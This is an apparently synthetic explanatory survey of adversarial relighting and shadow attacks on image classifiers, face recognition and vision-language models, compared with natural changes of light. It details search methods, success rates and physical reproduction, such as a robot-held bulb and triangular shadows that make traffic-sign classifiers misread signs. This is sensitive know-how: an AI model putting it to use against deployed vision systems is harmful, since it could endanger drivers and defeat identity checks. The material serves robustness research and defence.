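# Adversarial relighting and shadow attacks compared with natural changes of light

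## How light forms an image, and two ways to test a model against it

An image classifier is a program trained on many labelled examples to assign a label, such as "stop sign" or "no entry", to a photograph. Its input depends on both the object and the light. At noon, a stop sign appears as an even field of bright red pixels. Later in the day, a tree may shade half of the sign, making that half several times darker than the rest. At night, under headlights, the sign looks bright against a nearly black background, and the picture is grainy. A driver recognizes the sign each time, but a classifier may mislabel one of the three pictures.

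Such failures can happen by chance, but researchers can also cause them on purpose by searching for a light direction, a brightness or a cast shadow that makes a given classifier choose a wrong label, without altering the object itself. Relighting means computing how a photographed object would look under different light, and an attack that uses it is called adversarial relighting. An attack that darkens part of the object is called a shadow attack. Developers can also use this search for defence, by training a model on the most harmful light that the search finds. They often hope that this training will both protect the model from attackers and help it cope with a natural illumination shift, which is a difference in light between training and use that nobody chose in order to fool the model, such as a dim corridor or a road at dusk. The central question is whether training against attacks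 also helps with natural shifts.

Studies often fail to distinguish three possible outcomes of training a model against an attack. The model may resist that attack, it may do well on average in natural light, and it may keep or lose some of the visual information that its task needs. For example, a model that has learned to disregard colour is hard to fool with coloured lamps, but it is of little use for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones.

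### From light to pixels

A digital photograph is an array of brightness values, or three arrays (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. *Radiometry & Color*, a set of Berkeley lecture slides (Efros, 2026), describes each value as proportional to the number of photons that one sensor element catches in a given time. The number arriving from a given spot in the scene depends on the incoming light, the direction the surface faces and how much the surface reflects.

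The simplest useful model of this covers matte surfaces, which scatter the light they reflect evenly in all directions. Lecture slides from Virginia Tech give soft cloth, concrete and matte paint as examples. Because the scattering is even, a spot looks equally bright from wherever the camera stands, and its pixel value is a product of two numbers:

pixel = albedo × shading

Albedo is the share of light that the surface reflects. It belongs to the object and stays the same at noon and at midnight. Shading is the amount of light that reaches the spot, and it depends on the tilt of the surface. A surface that faces a lamp squarely receives the full beam. Tilt it by 60 degrees and the same beam spreads over twice the area, so each spot gets half as much; tilt it past 90 degrees and it gets nothing. Adding up these contributions from every direction around the object gives the shading. Liu, Tao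 and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, write the whole model as

$$R(p,\mathbf{n})=\rho(p)\int_{S^2}u(\omega)\,\max(\omega\cdot\mathbf{n},0)\,d\omega$$

Here R is the brightness of the point p, ρ is its albedo, **n** is the direction the surface faces, and u(ω) is the strength of the light from direction ω. The term with "max" is the tilt factor, which is set to zero for light from behind the surface.

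A single pixel value is not enough to separate an object's albedo from its shading. A value of 0.4 fits an albedo of 0.8 under a shading of 0.5, or an albedo of 0.5 under a shading of 0.8. Nayar, in *Radiometry and Reflectance*, calls interpreting image intensity under-constrained because there are more unknowns than measurements. A classifier therefore has to rely on patterns across many pixels, which a change of light can disturb.

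*Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) relights a photograph by multiplying each pixel by the ratio of new shading to old shading. Albedo cancels because it is the same before and after, so the method needs only estimates of the surface directions and the original light. Errors in those estimates carry over into the new picture. The ratio also becomes unreliable where the old shading was close to zero, because black regions of the photograph hold little detail to brighten.

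### Nine numbers for the light

To search over lighting, an attacker needs to describe it with a manageable list of numbers, called the lighting parameters. Light that arrives from all around is usually described with spherical harmonics, a fixed set of smooth patterns on a sphere. The light can be pictured as the glow of a large sphere with the object at its centre. Adding the patterns with the right weights builds up this glow, much as adding pure tones at the right volumes builds up a complicated sound. The weights, or coefficients, are the lighting parameters.

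The patterns are grouped by degree, from coarse to fine. Degree zero has one pattern, in which light is equally strong from every direction. Degree one has three, which brighten steadily across the sphere from bottom to top, left to right, and back to front. Degree two has five, which alternate between bright and dark more often. Light from an overcast sky is mostly the constant pattern with some of the bottom-to-top one. A window on the left adds weight to the left-right pattern. Colour needs a separate set of weights for each of the red, green and blue channels.

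Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan showed in *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps* that nine coefficients (one for degree zero, three for degree one and five for degree two) reproduce the shading of matte objects under distant light with an average error of only 1%. So few are needed because every spot on a matte surface gathers light from half of all directions, weighted by the tilt factor, and this averaging removes fine detail in the lighting. According to the formulas in Liu and colleagues, degree one passes into the shading at two thirds of its strength relative to the constant pattern, degree two at a quarter, degree three not at all, and degree four at about 4%. The nine coefficients fit a single hard lamp less well than a soft sky.

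All points on a flat traffic sign face the same way, so under distant light they all receive the same shading. Whatever the model's nine coefficients are, together they multiply the sign's whole face by one number per colour channel. The model can make the sign brighter, dimmer or more orange, but it cannot put half of it in shade.

Other descriptions of light use fewer or different parameters. Liu and colleagues also use a daylight model with three parameters, one for the haziness of the air and two for the sun's position. For a shadow attack, the parameters can be the corners of the shadow and its darkness.

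### What the matte model leaves out

Cast shadows are the most obvious omission. The cut-off in the tilt factor darkens surfaces that face away from the light, but the model cannot account for an object, such as a tree, blocking the light. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation of computing only light that travels directly from the source to the surface and on to the camera. *Nine Points of Light*, a paper on recognising faces under variable lighting, reports that a fairly small set of base images can still approximate an object's appearance when cast shadows are included, though it takes somewhat more of them. This approximation is little help in modelling the sharp edge of a particular shadow on a particular sign.

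A model restricted to direct light also leaves out light that bounces between surfaces, such as the red tinge that a brick wall gives to a white van parked beside it. The matte model leaves out highlights, because a glossy surface reflects much of its light at the mirror angle, so its brightness depends on where the camera is. Traffic signs depart even further from the matte model, since their coating sends headlight beams back towards the car, which makes the signs look bright to the driver at night.

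Headlights and indoor lamps violate another assumption, that all light comes from far away. A nearby lamp lights one end of a table more strongly than the other, and one set of spherical harmonic coefficients cannot describe both ends. Spherical harmonics can represent several distant lamps at once, because light adds up, but simpler models with a single light direction cannot represent several lamps.

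The remaining omissions arise inside the camera. A pixel value depends on the number of photons collected during the exposure. If the light halves, a camera with automatic exposure can double the exposure time and produce nearly the same photograph. A uniform dimming that looks drastic in a simulation may therefore hardly show in practice. Conversely, bright headlights in the frame can make the camera shorten the exposure, so that a sign at the edge of the picture comes out darker than any change in its own lighting would suggest.

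Noise is stronger relative to the signal in dim light. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe shot noise, which exists because light arrives in separate photons, and a random grain that can appear in low light. With shot noise, a sensor element that receives an average of 10,000 photons will typically be off by about 100, or 1%, while one that receives an average of 100 will be off by about 10, or 10%. Multiplying a noon photograph by a small number darkens it but keeps the clean detail of noon, which a camera rarely captures at night.

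### Searching for harmful light and training on it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, while keeping it similar to the original by some measure. The US standards institute NIST (2025) adds that people often cannot notice the alteration. Changes in lighting are usually noticeable. Moving the sun changes nearly every pixel by a visible amount, yet the result still looks like an ordinary photograph of the same object. Liu and colleagues therefore limit the lighting parameters instead of the pixels. Zhang and colleagues do the same, letting each of their nine coefficients change by at most a fixed amount ε. The perturbation set is all the versions of an image that such a limit allows.

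How an attacker searches this set depends on access to the model. With full access, the attacker can use gradients, which give the direction in which a small change raises the model's error fastest. The calculation has two links. One gives the effect of each pixel on the error, and the other gives the effect of each lighting parameter on the pixels. Multiplying them (the chain rule) gives the effect of the light on the error:

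$$\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial\,\text{light}}=\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial\,\text{image}}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{image}}{\partial\,\text{light}}$$

The attacker moves the light a small step in that direction, brings it back within the limit if necessary, computes the new image and repeats. This requires relighting software that can calculate how each pixel changes as the light changes, which is why the matte model, with its simple formula, is so popular in this work.

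A black-box attack does not use gradients. The attacker submits images and sees only the model's outputs, which are either confidence scores or, in the harder case that NIST describes, just the final label. Each trial requires a query, so the number of values the attacker has to vary matters a good deal. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, while lighting can be varied through nine coefficients and a shadow through its few corners.

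Adversarial training puts the search inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses, a minimum over a maximum. In their version the attacker adds a small change to the pixels. Written over lighting parameters instead, it becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\ell\in S}\;\text{Loss}\big(\theta,\,T(x,\ell),\,y\big)\right]$$

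where x is a photograph and y its correct label, ℓ is a setting of the light, S is the range of settings that the attacker may use, T(x, ℓ) is the photograph relit in that way, θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, and the loss measures how wrong the model is. The inner maximum is the attack: for each photograph, find the light that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that the average of these worst losses falls. In practice the two alternate. The program takes a batch of photographs, runs several search steps on each, relights them, and updates the weights on the relit versions with their correct labels.

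Worst-case lighting training searches the set of lighting settings S for the one that maximizes the model's loss, and trains the model on it. Random-lighting training instead uses the average loss over settings drawn at random from S, so it needs no search and takes much less computation. Comparing the two shows how much the search contributes beyond the effect of varied lighting.

Mądry and colleagues point out that if a model's worst-case loss is small enough, no permitted attack will fool it. For lighting, this guarantee covers only the settings in S as the software renders them, so it doesn't cover headlights on a reflective sign if S contains nothing like them. It also assumes that the search finds the maximum loss, whereas a gradient search can stop at a setting whose loss is higher than its neighbours' but not the highest in S.

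### The worst light and the average light

Testing has the same division between a maximum and an average. In a worst-case test, an attacker picks the most harmful member of the perturbation set for each image, and the model's accuracy on those images is its robust accuracy. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. A real search may miss the most harmful light, so the measured robust accuracy can be too high but never too low.

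An average-case test weights each kind of light by how often it occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich formally define the contrast with adversarial testing for image corruptions in general. Their average-case measure weights accuracy on each corruption by its estimated real-world frequency, while the adversarial measure takes the minimum over all small changes. Suppose a tester photographs 20 signs under 50 lights each, and a model fails on exactly one light per sign. Its average accuracy is 98%, but its robust accuracy over those 50 lights is zero because it fails at least once on every sign. The two tests can rank two models differently, since the average-case test depends on how often a harmful light occurs and the adversarial test depends only on whether that light is allowed. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, 2022) proposes an intermediate approach, training models to withstand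 most perturbations instead of all of them.

Tests also differ in whether their images are real. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test uses unmodified images and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to create it. A brightness filter applied at random strengths is therefore an average-case synthetic test, and good results on it are weak evidence of how a model will perform in a real car park at dusk. A tester can also look for the worst case among real photographs. Taori and colleagues do this by taking a run of nearly identical video frames and picking the one on which a classifier does worst. Evidence that training on worst-case lighting helps in natural light has to come from real photographs, and average results on them are only as representative as the places and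 times in which they were taken.

Accuracy on such photographs still needs a baseline. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher under the shift but loses more accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under the shift exceeds that of ordinary models with the same standard score. They also report relative robustness, the difference in shifted accuracy between a model with the special training and the same model without it. Training that lowers accuracy on both tests, but by less under the shift than on the standard test, can improve effective robustness while reducing relative robustness. For a developer deciding whether to train on worst-case light, relative robustness matters most.

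## Attacks that search over the direction and strength of light

### The first fast search

Before 2018, searching for adversarial lighting was slow. One method passed gradients through a neural network that imitated a renderer, a program that draws 3D scenes, and took 12 minutes on average to find a single adversarial example. Liu and colleagues cut this to a few seconds by writing a differentiable renderer, which draws the scene and also uses formulas to calculate how each pixel would change if any one lighting parameter changed. Later attacks reuse much of their method.

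The search is fast because it assumes the matte model. In that model each pixel is a weighted sum of the lighting coefficients, so its derivative with respect to a coefficient is that coefficient's weight, which depends on the albedo and orientation of the surface at that point. The search combines this derivative with the classifier's gradient through the chain rule, and each step lowers a loss that falls as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label adds a term that falls as confidence in that label rises.

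Liu and colleagues tested this attack on 3D models of everyday objects, rendered in front of a background under lighting taken from a real place. They chose camera positions and backgrounds for which ResNet-101, a standard classifier trained on photographs, gave the right label, and then let the search change the light. Under the resulting light, ResNet-101 labeled a T-shirt as a miniskirt with 28% confidence, compared with 21% for T-shirt. In another scene, its top label was "water tower" at 48%, ahead of "street sign" at 18%. An attack usually took fewer than ten steps.

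The attack describes the light with 49 coefficients per colour channel, which takes spherical harmonics up to degree six. The 40 coefficients beyond the usual nine barely affect the shading of a matte surface, so the search hardly changes them. The search also allows the weighted sum of the harmonics to fall below zero in some directions, which would mean negative light that no real lamp can emit.

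Lighting chosen to fool one network often fooled others too. Liu and colleagues took 5,000 adversarial examples made against a ResNet and tested them on four other classifiers. The lighting attacks succeeded 81.2% of the time on AlexNet, 78.6% on SqueezeNet, 65.0% on VGG and 43.5% on DenseNet. These rates are hard to interpret without each network's error rate on the same renderings before the attack, since AlexNet, an old and fairly weak network, may have mislabelled some of them anyway. Even so, the DenseNet rate is high enough to suggest that the attacks exploit something the networks share.

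The lights also fooled the classifier from new viewpoints. Out of 500 views that the classifier had labelled correctly, a light optimised for one view fooled it on 29.4%, and a light optimised for five views fooled it on 64.2%. Changes to the object's shape, also optimised for five views, fooled it on only 3.6%. This matters when, for example, a car drives up to a stop sign, because an attack that works from only one angle would last a fraction of a second.

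In a test with 10,000 adversarial lights, where each coefficient could move by at most 0.1, lights from the search fooled the classifier more often than random lights did. Liu and colleagues then used their three-parameter daylight model to limit the search to plausible daylight. They still found lights that fooled the classifier, but these were harder to find, which they attributed to the small number of parameters. They give no success rate for daylight, so it is unclear how much harder the search became. All of these attacks are on rendered objects, although Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier on adversarial light and tested it on real photographs.

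### Relighting a face from one photograph

A photograph comes without a 3D model, so an attacker has to estimate the subject's shape before relighting it. Faces are a good target because they all have roughly the same shape. Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked face recognition networks such as FaceNet, which turn a photograph into a list of numbers. The similarity score for two photographs is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is close to 1 for two photographs of the same person if the network works well. A recognition system accepts a match when the score is above a threshold.

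The attack first estimates the surface directions of the face and the original light, then multiplies each pixel by the ratio of new to old shading. For example, a pixel on the bright cheek might have a value of 120 and an estimated shading of 0.8. If the new light lowers the shading to 0.5, the pixel becomes 120 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 75. A pixel of the same skin on the darker cheek, with a value of 60 and a shading of 0.4, becomes 105 if the new light raises the shading to 0.7. The bright and dark sides of the face have swapped, but the skin itself has not changed. If the program had wrongly estimated the bright cheek's old shading as 0.6, the new value would have been 100 instead of 75.

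The search then looks for the light that makes the relit face least similar to the original:

$$\hat{L}=\arg\min_{L'}\;\text{sim}\!\left(\phi\!\left(\frac{f(N,L')}{f(N,L)}\,I\right),\,\phi(I)\right)\quad\text{with}\quad |L'_i-L_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for each } i$$

I is the photograph, N the surface directions, L the original light, f the shading, and φ the recognition network. The search takes ten steps. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient for each of the nine coefficients, and moves that coefficient by ε/10 in the direction that lowers the similarity, so no coefficient can move by more than ε in total. The attack is designed to make a face hard to recognise, not to make one person pass for another.

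Ten rounds of relighting and gradient calculation for each photograph are too slow for some uses, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a network that produces the adversarial relighting in one pass. One part estimates the original light, a small middle part turns this estimate into an adversarial light, and a last part redraws the face under it. They first trained the estimating and redrawing parts on ordinary relighting and froze them. They then trained the middle part alone, with a loss that adds the similarity score to the average change in the pixels. The penalty on pixel changes replaces the fixed bound ε, so the network learns how far to move the light. In one variant, the middle part also adapts its weights to each face.

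### What the search adds to random light

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the search confuses FaceNet more than random relighting does, using two collections of celebrity and web photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. They took sixteen photographs of each person, relit eight, and compared these with the eight untouched ones. They measured the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that two photographs of one person get a higher similarity score than two photographs of different people. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On CelebA, FaceNet scored 0.9965 before any relighting. The table shows how the AUC changed as the bound ε grew, together with BRISQUE, an automatic score for how unnatural an image looks. A higher BRISQUE is worse, and the original photographs scored 33.48.

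| Bound ε | AUC, random light | AUC, searched light | BRISQUE, random light | BRISQUE, searched light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9962 | 0.9946 | 33.44 | 33.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.9953 | 0.9841 | 33.40 | 34.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.9928 | 0.8952 | 34.24 | 39.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.9506 | 0.7245 | 38.10 | 44.68 |

AUC values cluster near 1, so differences are easier to see in the share of comparisons ranked in the wrong order. This share was 0.35% for the original photographs. At ε = 0.4, it rose to 0.72% with random light and about 10.5% with searched light. At ε = 0.8, it was 4.9% with random light and 27.6% with searched light. FaceNet was nearly immune to moderate random changes of light but quite vulnerable to ones chosen by search. VGGFace2 showed the same pattern, with AUCs at ε = 0.4 of 0.9634 for random light and 0.8339 for searched light.

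Part of this gap arises because a random draw between −ε and ε moves each coefficient by only ε/2 on average, while the search can push every coefficient to the limit. A fairer comparison is between random light at 0.8, where the average move is 0.4, and searched light at 0.4. The image quality is similar, with BRISQUE scores of 38.10 for random light and 39.87 for searched light. The AUCs are 0.9506 and 0.8952, respectively. The search still lowers the AUC more than twice as much, but its advantage is much smaller than it appears in the table.

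Some of the gap may also come from a difference in rendering, because Zhang and colleagues report applying the random lights with a neural relighting network, whereas the search used the ratio formula. The one-step network allows a fairer comparison because it redraws faces with the same kind of neural relighter. Its AUC on CelebA was 0.963, between the values for random light at ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.8. On ArcFace, a recognition network it was not trained against, it did more harm than random light at any bound (0.855, against 0.877 for random light at ε = 0.8). The search does seem to find damaging lighting that random sampling misses, though the headline numbers probably overstate its advantage.

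At the largest bound, ε = 0.8, the faces produced by the search had a BRISQUE of 44.68, and NIQE, a second automatic measure of image quality, worsened from 4.23 to 5.70. Some of FaceNet's errors at this bound may therefore come from faces that look processed rather than from light that a camera could record.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, made the same comparison on newer models and got a different result. They attacked CLIP models, which label a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They described the light as three soft-edged bright spots, each with a position in the picture, a strength and a radius, and relit photographs with IC-Light, an image generator trained to redraw a picture under a given light. Computing gradients through such a generator is impractical, so they used an evolution strategy. The program draws 20 settings of the light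 at random, relights the photograph under each, shifts the centre of its next draw towards the settings that did the most harm, and repeats this up to 200 times. One attack can therefore require 4,000 relit pictures.

On 300 photographs, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 97% to 71% under random lights and to 46% under lights chosen by search. The larger EVA-CLIP fell from 98% to 93% under random lights and to 84% under searched ones. Random light therefore accounts for about half of OpenCLIP's loss (26 of 51 points), compared with under 4% of FaceNet's fall in AUC at ε = 0.4.

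This can happen even if CLIP copes with ordinary light no worse than FaceNet does. In this experiment, every relit picture passed through a generator that redraws the whole scene. GPT-4o, which the researchers used to rate naturalness on a 4-point scale, gave the untouched photographs 3.65, the randomly lit ones 2.56 and the searched ones 2.11. Most of the drop was already present under random lighting, so the random condition poorly represents natural light such as a dim room or a low sun. The search still had a real effect beyond that of random lighting, and this effect carried over to models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% correctly on the original photographs, 59% under random lights, and 48% under lights that the search had found using only a CLIP image encoder.

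### Reproducing the light with a real bulb

Zhang and colleagues also tried to recreate in a room the lighting found by their search. They photographed a volunteer under natural light, ran the search on that photograph, and then mounted a bulb on a robotic arm. For each camera frame, a program estimated the light on the face and drew it as a shaded ball. The brightest point on the ball gave the direction of the bulb, and the size of the bright area gave its distance. The arm moved the bulb until this ball matched the ball for the lighting found by the search, and the camera then took a final picture.

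The volunteer's original photograph had a similarity of 0.7099 to a reference photograph. The simulated relighting lowered this to 0.3107, and the real photograph under the bulb scored 0.5896, so the real drop was about 30% of the simulated one. The smaller drop is unsurprising, since a single bulb can only approximate a lighting pattern of nine coefficients, and a real face has shine and cast shadows that the matte model leaves out.

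The test on one volunteer shows that a real lamp, placed where the search indicates, can lower the similarity score, but not how often this happens or how large the drop usually is. Nor does it show that a system would have rejected the volunteer, because that depends on the threshold, and 0.5896 could fall on either side of it. Similarity scores also vary between ordinary photographs of the same person. Zhang and colleagues report that random relighting changed the score only slightly, which is weak evidence that the drop was more than ordinary variation, but a convincing test would need many people and several ordinary lamp positions for each. The set-up also favours the attacker, who has full access to the network and a robot to aim the lamp.

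The paper tests no defence, but its results hint at where one might begin. For each face, Zhang and colleagues recorded the direction in which the searched light differed most from the original. At small bounds these directions clustered around four positions, and at large bounds FaceNet was most sensitive to light from below. People are seldom lit from below in ordinary photographs, so FaceNet may have been trained on few such pictures. If so, a developer could collect or simulate them for training without running any search.

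### Harmful light inside the training range

These attacks may succeed because they find lights the model never met in training, in which case more varied training data would fix the problem. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* by controlling the training data completely. They rendered about half a million images of 3D objects from 11 categories, with 1,000 images per object, and placed the camera and lights at random each time. Each scene had one to four lights, each described by 11 numbers: three for position, three for the point it aims at, two for size and three for colour. Their renderer includes the shadows that an object casts on itself, so the light is more realistic than in the matte model.

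This is in effect random-lighting training on a large scale. Madan and colleagues then took new images that a model classified correctly and used an evolution strategy to search for a nearby light, still inside the training range, that made it fail. For ResNet-18, they found one for 42% of images, with an average change of 6.5% of the range. Across seven networks, the attack rate ranged from 25%, for a network designed to ignore shifts of the image, to 65%, for a vision transformer. Moving the camera was more harmful. An average change of 1.8% in the camera position made ResNet-18 fail in 71% of cases.

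So a model can be trained on the whole range of light and still have harmful lights close to most of the pictures it gets right, at least if the model is mediocre. The models tested here were mediocre, with accuracy from 58% to 82% on new random images of the training objects, and 75% for ResNet-18. A model that is wrong on a quarter of ordinary images will be right by only a small margin on many others, and a small change will make it get those wrong too. It would be useful to know whether the attack rate stays this high for a model with 95% accuracy.

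Madan and colleagues also looked for regions of the camera and light settings where errors clustered, but found no clear pattern. Zhang and colleagues, however, did find sensitive directions for faces. The results probably differ because the faces all share one shape and mostly look towards the camera, while the rendered objects appear from every side, so no single light is bad for all of them. A developer can add harmful lights to the training set by hand if they fall in a known region, but has to search for them if they are scattered.

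Madan and colleagues report that retraining on the failures does not remove them, but they tested this on abstract points with 100 coordinates each, not on images, so it is weak evidence about lighting. When they retrained with 20,000 adversarial points added to 100,000 ordinary ones, the search still succeeded every time.

Fewer studies vary the strength of light alone. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) tested a robot agent that looks for objects in simulated homes. The experimenters varied the strength of the indoor light from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and ran 200 episodes. The success rate rose and fell irregularly, with a difference of nearly ten percentage points between the best and worst settings. This suggests that darker light does not always make the task harder, but the variation could also be noise. With 200 episodes at each setting and a success rate near one half, each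 score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and chance alone could spread 21 independent scores over ten points or more. Using the same episodes at every setting would reduce that spread. The attack built on this observation changes the home's overall illumination, and the paper presents it as black-box.

### How freely the light may vary

The daylight result of Liu and colleagues suggested that an attacker limited to plausible light has fewer ways to fool a model. This is easier to check with newer attacks, because some papers report results with and without that limit.

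Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, attacked models that write captions for pictures. They too relit photographs with IC-Light. Because its standard modes can alter the content of the background as well as the light, they guided it with an image of light that blended smoothly from one colour to another. ChatGPT proposed the colours and the direction for each photograph. The attack first adjusted the colours and their balance, then the image of light pixel by pixel.

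They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote. The model BLIP-2 scored 1.330 on the original photographs. Adjusting only the few lighting parameters lowered the score to 1.136, a loss of about 15%. Adjusting only the pixels of the light image lowered it to 0.868, a loss of about 35%, and adjusting both lowered it to 0.811. Most of the damage therefore came from the part of the attack that least resembles real lighting, since an arbitrary pattern of pixels in the light image need not correspond to any lamp or window. ChatGPT's suggestions made little difference to the damage, since random starting colours gave a score of 0.829.

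Face relighting attacks are similar, but their purpose is now often protective. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, relight a person's photograph so that face-swapping software can no longer copy the person's identity. They search over nine spherical harmonic coefficients but fix two of them to avoid poor illumination, and add a penalty when any of the other seven leaves its usual range in the relighting network's training data. The search uses eight face recognition networks instead of the face-swapping software.

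Lyu and colleagues count a success when the source face is no longer the best match for the swapped face among 1,000 candidates. Against the face-swapping model MegaGAN, this happened for 1.6% of untouched photographs and 53.6% of relit ones. Faint pixel noise alone succeeded 44.4% of the time, and noise plus relighting 79.6%. When they made the penalty on unusual light ten times as heavy, the combined attack's success rate fell to 66.5%, still about 22 points above that of noise alone. The ablation did not include randomly relit faces, so it is unclear how much of the 53.6% is due to the search.

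People notice these changes. In a study with 72 participants, 34.5% of the ratings for the combined attack were 4 or 5 on a 5-point scale of visible artefacts, compared with 7.4% for the original photographs. Two other attacks, which use pixel noise, received these ratings more often, at 61.1% and 74.1%.

The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) likewise classifies the face attack of Zhang and colleagues as a way to hide a person's identity. *Lighting is Unreliable* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to video, where some software estimates a person's heart rate from tiny changes in the light that the skin reflects. The attack misled 11 such methods by adding subtle changes of light to the video. These methods depend on variations in brightness that a face recogniser could safely discard, so training them to ignore changes of light could also destroy the signal they measure.

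## Attacks that cast a shadow on a traffic sign

On sunny days, trees, poles and parked lorries can put half of a flat sign in shade, an effect that the relighting attacks described so far cannot produce. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) use this effect in *Shadows can be Dangerous*. Their program searches for the place where a single shadow makes a classifier misclassify a traffic sign. They chose shadows because drivers barely notice them, whereas the stickers, laser beams and projected patterns of earlier attacks look out of place.

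### A triangle and its darkness

The attack represents a shadow by its shape and darkness. The shape is a triangle, defined by the two coordinates of each of its three corners. A mask marks the sign's pixels, and the program darkens only the pixels inside both the triangle and the mask.

To darken them, the program converts the photograph to LAB, a colour system with one channel for lightness (L) and two for colour (A runs from green to red, B from blue to yellow). It multiplies L by the shadow coefficient k and leaves the colour channels alone:

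$$(L,\,A,\,B)\;\rightarrow\;(kL,\,A,\,B)$$

At k = 0.43, a pixel with a lightness of 70, on a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white, darkens to 0.43 × 70 = 30.1. At k = 0.70, the shadow is much fainter and the lightness falls only to 49. The amount of light falls by a larger proportion than the lightness does, because LAB lightness is scaled to human perception. By the standard conversion, the pixel keeps about 15% of its light at k = 0.43 and 43% at k = 0.70.

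Zhong and colleagues derived the value 0.43 from 400 real photographs in the SBU Shadow dataset, where the shadows are marked, by comparing the shaded areas with the lit ones. The average ratio of shaded to lit was 0.43 for L, 0.99 for A and 0.90 for B. Real shadows therefore change lightness much more than colour, which matches the model's assumption. The measurement is rough, because the shaded and lit parts of a photograph may show different materials, and k varied widely between photographs.

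The model also reduces the contrast of a sign's print more than a real shadow would. A real shadow dims a white background and a black digit by the same proportion. Multiplying LAB lightness by 0.43 leaves a pale pixel of lightness 70 with 15% of its light but a dark pixel of lightness 20 with about 32%, so the contrast between them roughly halves. This loss of contrast may explain some of the attack's success on edited images.

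### Why gradient estimates failed

The attack is black-box and uses the classifier's confidence scores. It searches for the positions of the shadow's corners that minimize confidence in the correct label, and stops once another label scores higher.

One common black-box method estimates gradients by changing each parameter slightly and measuring how the score changes. Zhong and colleagues tried it, but the estimates kept vanishing or exploding. They suspect this happens because the corners of the triangular shadow sit on whole pixels and every pixel is either in the shadow or out of it. If a change is too small to bring a new pixel into the shadow, the score stays the same, so the estimated slope is zero. If the change is just large enough to shade a new row of pixels, the score jumps. For example, if the score jumps by 0.02 after a change of 0.001, the estimated slope is 20, which would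 move the corner far off the sign.

They switched to particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocks of birds looking for food. Each particle is a candidate triangle that moves by changing the positions of its corners. In every round, the program tests all the triangles on the classifier, then steers each particle towards the best triangle it has found and the best any particle has found. The method only compares scores, so sudden jumps in them do no harm. If a swarm fails, the program starts again with a new random one, up to a total of five attempts.

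### Success rates on edited photographs

Zhong and colleagues attacked two small networks, one trained on the 16 most common types of US sign in the LISA dataset and one on 43 types of German sign in the GTSRB dataset. The networks read 99.63% and 99.00% of untouched test signs correctly. The researchers left out signs that were already dark or in shade. The table shows the attack success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack for five values of k.

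| k | Success, US signs | Success, German signs | Queries, US signs | Queries, German signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100.00% | 97.37% | 26.6 | 98.3 |
| 0.30 | 99.73% | 95.14% | 38.4 | 112.8 |
| 0.43 | 98.23% | 90.47% | 91.2 | 126.8 |
| 0.55 | 93.18% | 84.25% | 169.2 | 188.3 |
| 0.70 | 72.71% | 66.73% | 293.4 | 343.4 |

At the average darkness of a real shadow, nearly every sign has some triangular shadow that makes the network misread it. Fainter shadows work less often and take longer to find, but even at k = 0.70 the attack succeeds on at least about two thirds of signs for each network. The networks misread at most 1% of the untouched signs, so the shadows caused nearly all of these errors.

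Shadows with more complicated shapes fool the network more often. In a separate test, triangles fooled the German network on 90.80% of signs and nine-sided shapes on 97.59%. Zhong and colleagues kept to triangles because shapes with many corners look unnatural and are hard to produce with a real object.

In *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) repeated the attack on five signs from Google Street View, using the same kind of US network. Since the signs appeared at various angles, they used edge detection to outline each one automatically. The network misread all five, with 78% to 94% confidence in the wrong label. It mistook the stop sign for a pedestrian crossing. Other networks may be harder to fool. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested several classifiers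 against digital shadows, patches of light and obstructions. They found that networks with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to straighten and centre the image first, resisted best.

### From edited photographs to a camera

A triangular shadow that fools the classifier in one photograph may not do so when the camera is two metres further back. Zhong and colleagues therefore scored each triangle on the original image and ten random variations of it, which differed in resolution, brightness, viewing angle, motion blur and k. The search minimised the classifier's average confidence in the correct label across all eleven images.

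Suppose one triangle cuts the confidence to 0.05 on the original but leaves it at 0.80 on the ten variations, an average of about 0.73. Another cuts it only to 0.30, but on all eleven. The search selects the second triangle, which is more likely to still work if the distance or angle changes.

A majority vote over many frames could also protect a car, provided the errors are spread across different wrong labels. So once the search found a wrong label, the program ran the search again to raise the average confidence in that label.

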